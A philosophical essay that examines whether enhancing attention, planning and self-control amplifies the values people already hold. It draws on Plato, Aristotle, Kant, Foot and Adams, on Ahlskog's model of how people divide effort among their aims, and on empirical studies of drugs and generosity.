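# Does enhancing people's capacities amplify whatever values they already hold?

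## Capacities, values and kinds of enhancement

Cognitive enhancement means raising abilities such as attention, memory, reasoning or planning above a person's current level. Suppose two people take a pill that improves focus and planning. One designs vaccines. The pill helps her read trial data for six hours without drifting, catch a dosing error she would have missed, and start the next trial a month early. The other runs an investment fraud. The pill helps him keep his forged statements consistent, remember which client heard which story, and stop spending the money in ways that attract notice. The drug works the same way in both people, but it helps her get a vaccine to more people and helps him take more people's savings.

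The case is simplified but plausible. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, notes that a sizeable share of American college students say they use methylphenidate (Ritalin) when they study, hoping for better exam results. Presumably not all of them plan to use their degrees well.

The two cases illustrate the amplification claim, which is that enhancing a capacity makes an agent more effective at its existing aims without changing them. Psychologists have made a version of this claim about self-control. Wennerhold and Friese (2022), in *Challenges in the conceptualization of trait self-control as a psychological construct*, quote Baumeister and Alquist's 2009 remark that good self-control makes torturers and criminals "all the more effective at their heinous occupation".

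If *e* is how effective someone is and *v* is the worth of what they aim at, the good they do is roughly *e* × *v*, where *v* is positive for the vaccine researcher and negative for the fraudster. According to the amplification claim, the pill raises *e* and leaves *v* unchanged, so the researcher does more good and the fraudster more harm. But the pill might not make the fraudster more effective if the fraud is limited by a shortage of gullible clients rather than by poor concentration. It might also change *v*, since a person who can think for longer may spend some of that time wondering whether to carry on. And a single number for *v* is crude, because people have many aims of uneven merit.

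### Executive capacities and values

The abilities in the story are self-control, sustained attention and planning. These are executive capacities, which a person uses to carry out aims. They overlap, but only self-control requires a temptation to resist. In *Resolving Two Tensions in (Neo-)Aristotelian Approaches to Self-control*, Haug borrows an example from the psychologists Fujita, Carnevale and Trope. A basketball player taking a free throw in a crowded arena has to regulate himself, but nothing tempts him to miss, so the throw takes no self-control. Refusing cake that one wants but thinks one should not eat does take self-control.

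People can also resist a desire before it arises. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and a student who works in the library to avoid the temptations at home does the same on a smaller scale. On the broad view of self-control that Haug describes, both are exercising self-control against desires they can foresee, so self-control includes a good deal of planning. The underlying mechanisms also seem to overlap. Yahya (2021), in *Breaking Beyond the Borders of the Brain*, lists executive attention, inhibition and working memory among the mental functions that common self-control strategies recruit. A drug that sharpened one of these functions could plausibly improve all three executive capacities.

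Wennerhold and Friese want psychologists to distinguish ability from the willingness to use it, because a person may miss a goal for lack of ability or because they never cared about it enough. Existing questionnaires combine the two in a single score, counting both "I am good at resisting temptation", which is about ability, and "I am not easily discouraged", which is about motivation. The distinction matters for the claim that enhancement amplifies the values people already hold. A fraudster who takes a pill that adds only ability may still not make the effort to use it. A pill that adds drive changes how much he wants things, and perhaps which things he wants, so it fits poorly with the part of the claim about values he already holds.

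Values are what an agent wants for its own sake or judges worth pursuing. Most of the time wanting and judging agree. When they conflict, as with the cake, a person may act against their own better judgement, which Greek philosophers called *akrasia*. Self-control helps people follow their judgement, so its effect on the fraudster depends on whether his fraud reflects what he judges worthwhile or only what he wants. If he has decided that deceiving clients is a fine way to live, more self-control helps him deceive them. But the same pill may help him stop if he thinks fraud is wrong and keeps returning to it because the money is easy. His record of past frauds would look much the same in both cases.

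### Treatment, cognitive enhancement and moral enhancement

Douglas distinguishes treatment, in which doctors use biomedical technology to maintain or restore health, from biomedical enhancement, in which people use the same technology to alter someone who is already healthy. He does not use "enhancement" as a term of praise. Methylphenidate can be either, since it is a treatment for a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and an enhancement for a healthy student who takes it before an exam. The amplification claim could be true of both, because a fraudster can use better planning whether a drug has restored a lost ability or added to a normal one. The distinction matters more for interpreting evidence, because a drug that corrects a patient's deficit may do much less for someone who has none.

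Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to make a person's motives or conduct morally better, and moral bioenhancement is moral enhancement by drugs, genetic change or other biological means. Douglas uses a narrower definition that mentions only motives. On his account, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one may reasonably expect to leave her with morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. One motive may therefore get worse if the rest improve enough. The definition depends on reasonable expectation rather than on how things turn out, and it allows any means, including patient self-education. His examples are weakening an aversion to certain racial groups and weakening impulses to violent aggression. He admits that aggression is occasionally the right response, such as when one person attacks another in the street,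 but he thinks such emotions are mostly bad motives in themselves and obstacles to good ones, because they cloud reasoning and limit sympathy.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu draw a distinction that bears more directly on executive capacities. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they imagine someone who ought to save drowning people. Swimming lessons would help, as would spectacles for reading the instructions on the rescue equipment, but neither would make the rescuer a morally better person. In their view, moral enhancement has to strengthen the disposition to try to do what one thinks one ought to do, for its own sake. They treat the capacity to succeed once one tries as a separate matter. They identify altruism and a sense of justice as the central moral dispositions. Courage, conscientiousness and steadfastness count only in a wider sense, to the extent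 that they make a person more likely to act on those two.

Planning and attention clearly belong in the same category as the swimming lessons. Self-control is harder to classify. It helps people succeed, but it also helps them keep trying when they are tired or tempted. In someone with decent judgement, though not in someone with vicious judgement, that looks very like the disposition Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen. The condition they attach to courage probably applies to self-control too, so whether boosting it is a moral improvement depends on what the person will use it for.

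The border between treatment and enhancement is less clear for morals than for attention. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles and found little discussion of how moral bioenhancement differs from treating pathological deficiencies in morality. For example, someone who uses a drug to lower a violent man's aggression could call it treatment or enhancement.

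### Whose standards define self-control

Psychologists do not all mean the same thing by self-control, and one of the differences can settle the amplification question before anybody collects data.

Self-control is usually defined in terms of the agent's own goals. Haug quotes a definition that Duckworth, Gendler and Gross call consensual, "the self-initiated regulation of conflicting impulses in the service of enduringly valued goals". Yahya also defines it in terms of achieving one's goals, and Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond resistance*, give the traditional definition as the capacity to regulate thoughts, emotions and behaviour in line with long-term goals. None of these definitions specifies what the goals are. *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing* reports a variant used by criminologists who work with Situational Action Theory, an account of why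 people break rules. They define self-control as the capacity to act on one's own personal morality under external pressure to act otherwise. By this definition, a gang member who refuses to inform on his friends because he believes in loyalty would be exercising self-control.

Other researchers include social approval in the definition of self-control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-Control Promote Prosocial Behavior?*, describe it as a capacity that makes people's thoughts and behaviour conform to "the norms of social morality" and helps them reach their goals. *Violence Under Control*, a study of women convicted of violent crimes, defines it as the ability to override impulses and behave according to established social norms. The definition in *Effects of physical activity and self-control on mobile phone addiction* requires conformity with social expectations. Baumeister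 and colleagues give a mixed definition, reproduced in *Decomposing Self-Control*, that lists morals and social expectations alongside the pursuit of long-term goals.

The fraudster resists every temptation to spend, keeps to his schedule for years and never loses his temper with a client. He has excellent self-control by the goal-based definition but little by the social one, because fraud violates social norms. Under the social definition, a drug that helped him run the fraud better would not count as raising his self-control, and any drug that did raise it would, by definition, have made him more law-abiding. No study of fraudsters could then find a case of self-control serving a bad aim, because the definition rules it out before anyone looks at the evidence.

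The social definition of self-control, as the suppression of socially unacceptable impulses, does not guarantee good conduct. Norms can be cruel, and under this definition a person who defies cruel norms out of conscience lacks self-control. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric validation of the Ego-undercontrol scale in Chinese college students*, object to the definition on other grounds. They call it value-laden because it implies that having less control is always undesirable, and they say the concept does not distinguish a spontaneous expression of warmth from unrestrained aggression.

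Li and colleagues asked whether self-control promotes prosocial behaviour, such as helping, donating and cooperating. Their definition of self-control involves conforming to social morality, which makes the question nearly circular. But they measured self-control in 1,182 Chinese middle-school students with the Brief Self-Control Scale, which has items such as "I'm good at resisting temptation" and "I'm lazy". A disciplined but dishonest person could score well on it, so a link between these scores and prosocial behaviour isn't true by definition. Six months later, students with higher scores reported somewhat more helping and sharing, with a direct coefficient of 0.12 after controls for age, gender and parents' education. The effect is modest and based on self-reports.

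The opposite mismatch occurs when researchers define self-control neutrally but measure it with a value-laden scale. Wennerhold and Friese point to items in the widely used Self-Control Scale such as "I eat healthy foods" and "I spend too much money". Someone who pursues a twenty-year plan with great discipline but doesn't care about healthy eating would score lower on the first item. So a correlation between such scores and respectable conduct may partly reflect items that reward respectable living. Wennerhold and Friese would instead ask whether a person has any long-term goals and can handle impulses that conflict with them, whatever those goals are.

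Laboratory tasks mostly achieve this. In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a word for a different colour, which has nothing to do with anyone's plans in life. But Wennerhold and Friese add that such tasks often measure stable differences between people unreliably and predict real-world outcomes poorly. Researchers who want to test the amplification claim therefore have to choose between questionnaires with some morality mixed in and tasks that mostly avoid this but are less informative about how people live. Either way, they need the goal-based definition, because the claim can't be tested under the social one.

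### The debate since 2008

Specker and colleagues date the debate over moral bioenhancement to two papers in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. In one, Douglas responded to a common objection to biomedical enhancement, that enhanced people gain at everyone else's expense, for example by beating others to jobs. He argued that this objection has little force against moral enhancement, because better motives tend to be good for other people. In the other, Persson and Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement raises the risk of catastrophe, because it speeds up the science that puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of a malevolent few. They acknowledged reasons in favour of cognitive enhancement but did not try to settle whether those reasons outweigh the risk.

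Their worry depends on something like amplification, since it requires people to become more capable while the motives of the worst of them stay the same. Amplification may not be what happens when people gain self-control, attention, planning or the power to reason, and even if it is, it may not be dangerous on balance. If the pill raises everybody's *e* by a tenth and leaves every *v* unchanged, the sum of *e* × *v* across a whole society also grows by a tenth, so a society in which the good work outweighs the fraud ends up better off. The claim that amplification is dangerous therefore needs a further premise, for instance that ability adds more to people's power to harm than to their power to help, or that some harms are so final that no amount of good work could make up for them.

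## Traits that serve good and bad aims alike

### Plato and Aristotle on cleverness

Plato made a version of the amplification claim about intelligence. In book VII of the *Republic*, Socrates describes men who are reputed to be bad but smart. He says such a man's mind quickly picks out whatever interests it. It sees well but works for bad ends, and "the sharper its sight the more mischief it accomplishes" (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930).

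The remark comes in an argument about education. Some teachers claim to put knowledge into a soul that lacks it, like putting sight into blind eyes. Plato thinks the soul can already see but is looking the wrong way. If an eye could not turn towards the light by itself, the whole body would have to turn, and in the same way the whole soul has to turn before the mind can see what is good. Sharpening the eye would not turn it, so a clever villain who became cleverer would keep his old aims. In a note, Shorey takes Plato to believe that nature fixes a person's intelligence. If so, Plato had no reason to ask what would happen if someone could sharpen a person's mind without changing their aims, which is roughly what a focus drug offers.

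Plato's remedy for capable villains was to redirect them early in life. With a different upbringing, he says, the same men would have seen higher things as keenly as they now see low ones. In terms of *e* × *v*, converting a person flips the sign of *v*. The gain is twice the harm they were doing, so the most capable villains are the most worth converting.

Plato's account of appetite fits the amplification claim less well. He blames the soul's downward gaze on "leaden weights" that attach to it through food and similar pleasures. If he is right, control over appetite partly determines what a person aims at, and a drug that weakened appetite might change someone's aims as well as their effectiveness. Such a drug could help a glutton, but it would do little for a fraudster who already lives frugally to avoid attention.

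In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever aim we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the aim is noble and is "mere smartness" if the aim is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and virtue, because practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and Aristotle thinks only a good person sees that premise correctly. Someone who starts from a bad aim can reason faultlessly and never discover the mistake.

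Aristotle says that a bad man who is clever gets what he set out to get by calculating correctly, and "he will have got for himself a great evil". He means harm to the schemer, not to the people he cheats. On this view, better planning harms a fraudster even if nobody catches him. A reader can doubt that and still accept the distinction between cleverness and wisdom.

Aristotle also extends the point beyond the intellect. Some people, he says, are just, brave or "fitted for self-control" from birth. Children and animals have such dispositions too, but without reason they do harm, as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly. The blind man falls hard because he is strong, not because he has a wicked aim. Likewise, a devoted doctor with unusual perseverance might spend twenty years giving patients a treatment that hurts them. The product *e* × *v* has no obvious place for this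 case, since the doctor's aim is good and her capacities are excellent, yet more perseverance does more damage.

### Kant's scoundrel

Kant opens the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by arguing that nothing is good without limitation except a good will. Intelligence, judgement, courage, resoluteness, persistence and self-control can all become harmful if the will that uses them is bad. Wealth, power and even good health can too, as when a fraudster inherits a fortune and becomes more capable of fraud, so on Kant's account the point is not specific to mental abilities.

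Kant then discusses moderation in the passions, self-control and sober reflection, which come closest to executive capacities. He concedes that they seem to be part of a person's inner worth and that the ancients praised them unconditionally. But he says that without the principles of a good will, they too can become extremely evil. He gives the example of a scoundrel, whose cold-bloodedness makes him far more dangerous and also "immediately more abominable in our eyes".

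That sentence contains two claims, and only the one about danger concerns amplification. A cool scoundrel can wait for the right moment, cover his tracks and stick to his plan, so he does more harm than a rash one with the same aims. This causal claim has exceptions. A man whose only crime is starting bar fights would become less dangerous if he learned to keep his temper.

The claim that coolness makes the scoundrel "immediately" more abominable is about how people judge him. Thomas Abbott's older translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, has "directly" instead. Kant means that people think worse of the man for the coolness itself, without first estimating the extra harm it could cause. Suppose the police arrest two would-be poisoners before either has hurt anyone. One bought the poison an hour ago in a fury, and the other has a six-month timetable in his desk. The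 timetable may well make the second man seem worse, even though neither has done any harm. This fits Kant's view that a good will that accomplished nothing would still shine like a jewel, which gives him reason to judge a bad will apart from its results too.

A person can agree with Kant that traits like self-discipline make a wrongdoer more dangerous without agreeing that they make him more abominable. For example, a commenter on the blog post *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) finds something to admire in the courage and self-discipline of a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause, but grants that most people would prefer Nazis to be weak and spineless, because then their cause would fail.

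A killer's coolness may repel people because it is evidence of his values. Someone who kills in a rage may be acting against his own judgement, whereas a patient killer has had months to change his mind and has not. Coolness produced by a drug would be weaker evidence of what he cares about, but he would be no less dangerous.

In *Kant on self-control*, Vujošević (2024) argues that Kant gives self-control a role in choosing ends as well as in carrying out decisions already made. In choosing ends, self-control is the ability to turn one's attention away from feelings and impressions. The opening of the *Groundwork* gives too narrow a picture, and readers who rely on it see self-control only as a tool for carrying out decisions. Kant's example of the Roman dictator Sulla, who held firmly to evil principles, seems to support this reading. On Vujošević's account, a ruthless dictator may be excellent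 at pursuing his goals and still fail to resist the temptation to lower his standards when he adopts them.

If Vujošević is right, self-control in Kant's full sense is not neutral, and a drug that improved control over attention might sometimes improve a person's aims. It would presumably help people who already feel drawn to a higher standard. A dictator who does not has nothing to redirect his attention to, and he can use the extra control in his campaigns.

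### Foot on the murderer's courage

Philosophers in the virtue tradition ask whether a villain's courage or self-control is a virtue at all. An old answer is that it cannot be. Ray, in *A Fact About the Virtues*, quotes the definition Thomas Aquinas upheld in the thirteenth century, on which a virtue is a good quality of the mind "of which no one can make bad use". According to *Definition of Virtue*, Peter Lombard had assembled this definition from the works of Augustine, and it spread because theologians used Lombard's *Sentences* as their standard textbook for centuries. On this definition, self-control that a fraudster can use to steal is not a virtue.

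By 1978 the opposite view, that people sometimes display virtues in bad actions, was so common that Philippa Foot, in her essay "Virtues and Vices", could name only Peter Geach as a notable exception. Foot herself saw a difficulty with it. The blog post *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words* quotes her example of a murder for gain that the killer has to carry out in the face of real danger. She asks whether people would be happy to call it an act of courage. The killer is certainly no coward, but Foot suggests that this may show only that he lacks a second defect, and one defect can neutralise another. She cites Aquinas's remark that a blind horse is better off if it is slow.

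Enhancement risks helping people with bad aims do more harm. Suppose a greedy fraudster keeps forgetting what he told each client. His bad memory protects the public. A pill that fixes it would give him an ability most people would be glad to have, but his clients would lose more money.

Foot argues that a single bad act does not show that the murderer's courage is not a virtue *in him*, because the same courage will often help him do innocent or good things for himself, his family and his friends. In a passage that *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* reproduces, she compares the word "courage" to words such as "poison" and "solvent". Arsenic is a poison, but it does not act as a poison everywhere. Similarly, courage is a power of producing good action and good desires, but it does not operate as a virtue when a murderer turns it to bad ends. This explains why people will say that the murder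 "took courage" yet hesitate to call it a courageous act.

The comparison also covers a failure that involves no bad aim. Foot holds that wisdom always operates as a virtue but that prudence does not. In some people, prudence is an over-anxious concern for safety and propriety, and they miss much good by avoiding anything that might bring trouble. Prudence is probably the traditional virtue closest to planning, so better planning might help a timid person lead an even more timid life.

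It is not entirely clear how far Foot agrees with Aquinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* attributes to her the view that virtue always results in good action. On that reading, a murderer who has mastered his fear is daring or bold but only appears courageous, because courage also requires a good end. In the poison passage, however, Foot calls the murderer's courage a virtue and denies only that it operates as one in the murder. In 1989 she added that people may speak of an act of courage when the evil end is distant, as when a soldier in an unjust war saves his companions. A drug that steadies the soldier's hands for the rescue also steadies them for the next attack on a village, where the evil end is no longer distant.

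The poison comparison offers some encouragement to someone deciding whether to offer such a drug widely, because it implies that courage and self-control characteristically do good and that the murderer is an exception. But Foot is explaining what the word "virtue" means, and the comparison doesn't show how often the exceptions occur or how bad they are. People learned that arsenic is poisonous from what it did to those who swallowed it, and a claim that extra self-control characteristically does good would need similar evidence.

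Ray defends Aquinas's definition but recognises that the defence can become empty. For example, a teacher might give an undeserving student credit out of apparent kindness. If we deny that this is real kindness only because the act is wrong, the thesis reflects just "an arbitrary decision" about how to use a word. The definitions of self-control that require socially approved conduct have the same weakness. Ray looks for support in facts about human action instead. He argues that an action is intelligible only if it aims at some good, and that people imagine virtues serving unworthy ends largely because they consider actions apart from the goods they aim at. The fraudster, for instance, may want a secure old age for his parents. That makes him easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the loss to the people whose savings he took.

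### Adams on structural virtues

Robert Adams counts self-control as a virtue even though it need not have a good end of its own. West (2016), in *Willpower and the Cultivation of Virtue*, quotes Adams's distinction between motivational and structural virtues from his 2006 book. Motivational virtues, such as generosity, are defined by the goods a person favours. A generous person, for example, cares about other people's wellbeing. Structural virtues, which include courage, self-control, patience and perseverance, are features of how a person organises and manages "whatever motives one has". Adams describes their excellence as a matter of "personal psychic strength".

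A woman who runs into a burning building to save a child wants the child to live and is afraid of the fire. Her concern for the child belongs with the motivational virtues. She is courageous because she manages her fear well enough to act on that concern. Someone who ran into the same fire to rescue a bag of stolen cash would have to manage the same fear.

Adams's distinction between structural and motivational virtues closely matches the amplification claim. Strengthening a structural virtue raises *e*, and strengthening a motivational virtue raises *v*. The distinction also classifies self-control more clearly than grouping it with Persson and Savulescu's swimming lessons did, because Adams can call self-control a virtue while denying that more of it improves anyone's aims.

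If perseverance helps a thief steal just as it helps a nurse care for patients, it is hard to see why it is a virtue and not merely a strength. This objection has some force against Adams in particular, because *A theory of virtue* (Adams, 2010) defines moral virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good", and the thief's perseverance is not for the good. One possible reply is that traits like perseverance belong to any complete good character because nobody could hold to good aims for long without them, but a successful criminal career requires them too.

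Adams could also hold that governing one's own conduct is admirable whatever it is for, because by excellence he means something admirable in itself and not merely useful. He would then agree with the reader who admires the disciplined Nazi and disagree with Kant, who thinks coolness makes a scoundrel worse. Examining what the trait does probably can't settle the disagreement, because all three can agree on that. Robert C. Roberts, from whom Adams took the distinction, prefers to call these traits "virtues of willpower" but also calls them "strengths", a name that avoids most of the difficulty.

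West compares these traits to the flying buttresses of a cathedral, which could equally hold up a den of thieves. He adds that people can use willpower to dismantle their own immoral attitudes. A fraudster who already despises his work might do this with the help of a pill, and his aims would then change. But he needs a better motive to begin with, which willpower does not supply.

### What a drug would strengthen

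All of these views are compatible with the pill having the same effect on the contented fraudster, whose forged statements are equally consistent whichever view is right. For Aquinas, the pill does not give him a virtue. For Foot, at least in the poison passage, it strengthens a power that does not operate as a virtue while he is defrauding people. For Adams, it strengthens a structural virtue.

The practical worry remains even if real self-control requires good ends. The drug would then strengthen something less than the virtue, such as the ability to resist an impulse or keep to a plan, which is the ability the fraudster needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as a settled disposition to notice, value, feel, desire and choose in certain ways. To produce that in the fraudster, a drug would have to change what he values, which would make it a moral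 enhancement as well as a cognitive one.

The choice of words could still affect how people receive the drug. On Adams's view, though not on the stricter one, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as strengthening a virtue, and a buyer could easily take that to mean it makes people good.

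## How extra capacity is spread across an agent's aims

The fraudster has aims besides fraud. He may coach his daughter's football team and visit his mother on Sundays, and if a pill gives him two more hours of good concentration a day, he could spend some of that time on these activities. The product *e* × *v* includes only one aim. To predict how he will use the extra capacity, we need to know how people divide their effort among their aims.

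### Ahlskog's model

In *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, Ahlskog (2017) offers a simple model. A person has a limited amount *G* of some resource, such as money, mental energy or waking hours. They divide it between their own interests, a narrow group of family and friends, and a wide group that includes strangers, people very unlike them and causes such as the climate. The division depends on three weights: *s* for self-interest, *n* for concern for the narrow group and *w* for concern for the wide group.

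Ahlskog assumes that each further unit spent on the same recipient matters less to the giver than the one before, and he represents this with square roots. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the amounts that go to the self, the narrow group and the wide group, the person chooses them so that they add up to *G* and make this sum as large as possible:

*s*√*x* + *n*√*y* + *w*√*z*

At the best division, one more unit would be worth the same to the giver wherever it went, because otherwise they could do better by moving a unit from one use to another. One more unit for the self adds about *s*/(2√*x*), and one more for each of the other two adds about *n*/(2√*y*) and *w*/(2√*z*). Setting the three equal makes √*x*, √*y* and √*z* proportional to the weights, so the amounts are in the ratio *s*² : *n*² : *w*².

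Raising one weight therefore takes resources away from the other two recipients. A man who comes to care more about his family will do less for strangers, even if he cares about strangers as much as before. This is why Ahlskog would start by reducing self-interest. Raising *G* increases all three amounts and keeps their proportions the same. Ahlskog compares this to a poor man who can give little to charity despite his good intentions. If his income rises, he can give more without becoming any kinder. Ahlskog concludes that extra cognitive capacity is a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and "nobody loses".

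Suppose a woman has weights of 6 for herself, 3 for her family and friends and 1 for everyone else. To keep the numbers round, suppose also that she divides *G* in proportion to these weights, as she would if Ahlskog's formula used logarithms instead of square roots. If *G* is 100, she spends 60 units on herself, 30 on the narrow group and 10 on the wide group. If a pill raises *G* to 150, she spends 90, 45 and 15. Under Ahlskog's own formula, the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so she would start from about 78, 20 and 2, and those amounts would also rise by half.

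Ahlskog limits his argument to people with at least a little concern for others. He excludes psychopaths and people with antisocial disorders, and he concedes in a footnote that a larger *G* makes someone with antisocial preferences behave worse. He also accepts that his proposals would not stop the few corrupt people who might build weapons of mass destruction.

He describes antisocial preferences as negative values of *n* or *w*, but his formula cannot represent them properly. A man with a negative *w* would give strangers nothing, since zero is the least he can give. Hurting people takes effort, so the budget needs a separate weight for it. Suppose a man has weights of 5 for himself, 3 for his family and 2 for tormenting a neighbour. With *G* at 100, he spends 30 units on his family and 20 on tormenting the neighbour. With *G* at 150, he spends 45 and 30, so both rise by half.

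### Whether the proportions hold

The proportions stay fixed only if every aim has the same curve. Returns diminish faster for some aims than for others. A father can read only so many bedtime stories before the child falls asleep, and the rest of his extra time that evening may go to his stamp collection. As long as giving more to each aim still adds some value, the amount each receives rises with *G*, but the proportions change.

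Ahlskog admits that nobody has directly tested his claim about cognitive capacity. Studies of tired people could show what happens when *G* falls, but lack of sleep also dampens empathy, so it may change the weights too. In the usual economic games, participants divide a fixed sum of money, so *G* stays the same however alert they are.

Researchers can vary money more easily than mental energy. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked Spanish students to commit a fraction of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The average gift was €2.40 from a €5 prize, €26.19 from €100 and €219.88 from €1,000. Gifts grew, as Ahlskog would expect, but the share fell from 48% to 26% and then 22%. The experimenters ran the €100 version online during the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown, so its result is harder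 to compare with the other two.

The share that people spend on others does not always fall as they gain resources. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports on a programme that gave randomly chosen low-income Americans $1,000 a month. Their overall spending rose by $310 a month, with increases in almost every category. Support for other people, which included gifts, loans, donations and alimony, rose by only $22, but that was 26% more than the comparison group spent and the largest proportional rise of any category. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, 200 people in seven countries who received $10,000 from wealthy donors spent over $6,400 of it on purchases that benefited others. In both studies, people with more to spend gave more in absolute terms, but the proportion seems to depend on who they are and how the money reaches them.

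The better-off recipients in the American programme hardly increased their spending, and their earnings fell more than those of poorer recipients. This suggests some of them used the money to work less. People could use extra mental capacity in the same way. For example, a student who finishes an essay in four hours instead of six may spend the extra two hours at the pub.

Comparing rich people with poor people is a weaker test than giving the same person more money, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) deliberately misdelivered letters to households in a Dutch city to see who would send them on. Rich households returned 81% and poor households 38%. An earlier version, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor* (2017), concluded that the two groups cared equally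 about others and that the rich simply had more money. The 2021 paper is more cautious. After controls for financial pressure and other factors, a gap of 31 percentage points remained for letters whose contents were worthless to anyone but the addressee.

Another pattern in the same data is closer to Ahlskog's case. Among poor households, the return rate fell by about eight percentage points with each week since payday, while rich households showed no such trend. The decline presumably reflects poor households having less money as the month goes on, rather than caring less about strangers.

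Money may still be a poor stand-in for attention. Liebe, Schwitter and Tutić (2022), in *Individuals of high socioeconomic status are altruistic in sharing money*, asked 7,772 people in four countries to divide both a sum of money and an amount of time with someone else. Higher-status people gave more money but less time than lower-status people. A focus pill gives people something more like time than money, so someone who takes one might become more productive and share little of the gain.

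Current drugs also probably don't raise *G* by close to half. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil and set them knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. People took longer and tried more moves on the drugs than on placebo but packed less value, so whether their *G* rose or fell depends on whether it means effort or useful work.

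Improving one ability can also impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh passed a weak electric current through volunteers' brains. Stimulating one area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic, and stimulating another area had the opposite effects. Stimulating the first area might help the fraudster memorise his forged figures faster but make him slower to produce them when a client asks.

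### Scaling, reallocation and revision

The word "amplification" covers at least three effects. Scaling, which happens in Ahlskog's model when *G* rises, means more of everything. Reallocation means a person moves effort from impulses to plans while *G* stays the same. Revision means the weights change.

Better self-control mostly shifts effort from some aims to others. Suppose a man has 100 units of effort and spends 60 on his plans and 40 on whatever tempts him. With better self-control, he spends 80 on his plans and 20 on temptations. His planned output rises by a third and his impulsive output falls by half, although he is no more energetic or intelligent. If a pill also raised his total effort, *G*, to 150 units and he kept the same split, he would spend 120 on his plans, twice the original amount.

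Scaling and reallocation can have opposite effects on the same person. Suppose each unit this man spends on his plans does 1 unit of good, because he is a competent nurse, and each unit he spends on impulses does 2 units of harm, because he drinks and picks fights. At the start he spends 60 units on plans and 40 on impulses, which does 60 units of good and 80 of harm, a net of −20. If *G* rises by half and the proportions stay the same, the net falls to −30. If *G* stays at 100 but he moves to 80 units on plans and 20 on impulses, he does 80 units of good and 40 of harm, a net of +40. Reallocation can therefore turn a harmful person into a helpful one without changing his weights, which scaling can't do.

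Reallocation makes the contented fraudster a third more effective at defrauding his clients, because fraud is part of his plan. If a fraudster thinks fraud is wrong and is only tempted by it, the same pill makes him half as effective at it. The amplification claim describes scaling well, but it describes reallocation only if "existing aims" means the aims a person endorses on reflection, because the pill makes people less effective at satisfying their other desires.

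Some drugs do seem to revise people's values, which contradicts the claim that enhancement amplifies the values they already hold. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) asked healthy volunteers to trade money for mildly painful electric shocks to themselves or an anonymous stranger. On placebo, people would give up about 10p more per shock to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. Levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, removed that difference, and people who took it chose on average ten more shocks for the stranger over the whole experiment. The antidepressant citalopram instead raised the amount people would give up to prevent a shock, from 44p to 73p for a stranger and from 35p to 60p for themselves. Neither drug changed how much pain people could bear, so they probably changed how people weighed pain against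 money.

Dopamine does not always make people less considerate. Talbot, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, tested 37 patients on and off their dopamine medication. The patients could squeeze a handgrip hard to earn credits, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. They were more willing to work for themselves in both conditions, but the gap was smaller on medication. Neither their willingness to work for themselves nor their willingness to work for a stranger changed significantly on its own, and they earned about as many credits off the medication as on it. The medication shifted the balance between the two aims, apparently without changing total effort, which is closer to revising people's aims than to scaling them up.

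Levodopa is not a study drug, but methylphenidate is, and it also acts on dopamine. According to *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, methylphenidate makes people less deterred by mental effort when they judge how much a reward is worth. This effect is hard to classify. A person may do more of everything, as if *G* had risen. They may also turn from easy aims to demanding ones, such as forging a year of account statements, which looks more like a change in the weights.

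The weights are not very stable even without drugs. Ahlskog himself notes that new parents favour their kin more than they did before. Talbot's patients worked harder for their own rewards than for a stranger's, whereas participants in *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* worked as hard to spare a stranger pain as to spare themselves. In Zhang, Dong and colleagues' *Effort Expenditure Reduces Prosocial Decision‐Making* (2025), people who had earned ten yuan by rapid key-pressing turned down more requests to donate part of it than people who were given the same sum. So a pill could change how someone divides their effort just by changing their circumstances, for example if it helped them earn a promotion that brought new friends and new expenses.

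Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separable aims, and frequent revision of people's values would support that doubt. To find out how often revision happens, researchers would have to look at more than one activity. If the fraudster steals more after taking the pill, that fits all three effects. Under scaling, he would also spend more time with his daughter's team. Under reallocation, he would drink less and miss fewer appointments. Under revision, he might give up coaching because he cares less about it.

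### When somebody loses

Ahlskog's claim that nobody loses is true in a limited sense. When *G* rises and the weights stay fixed, the self, the narrow group and the wide group all receive more of the person's effort. But the model leaves out what the person takes from others.

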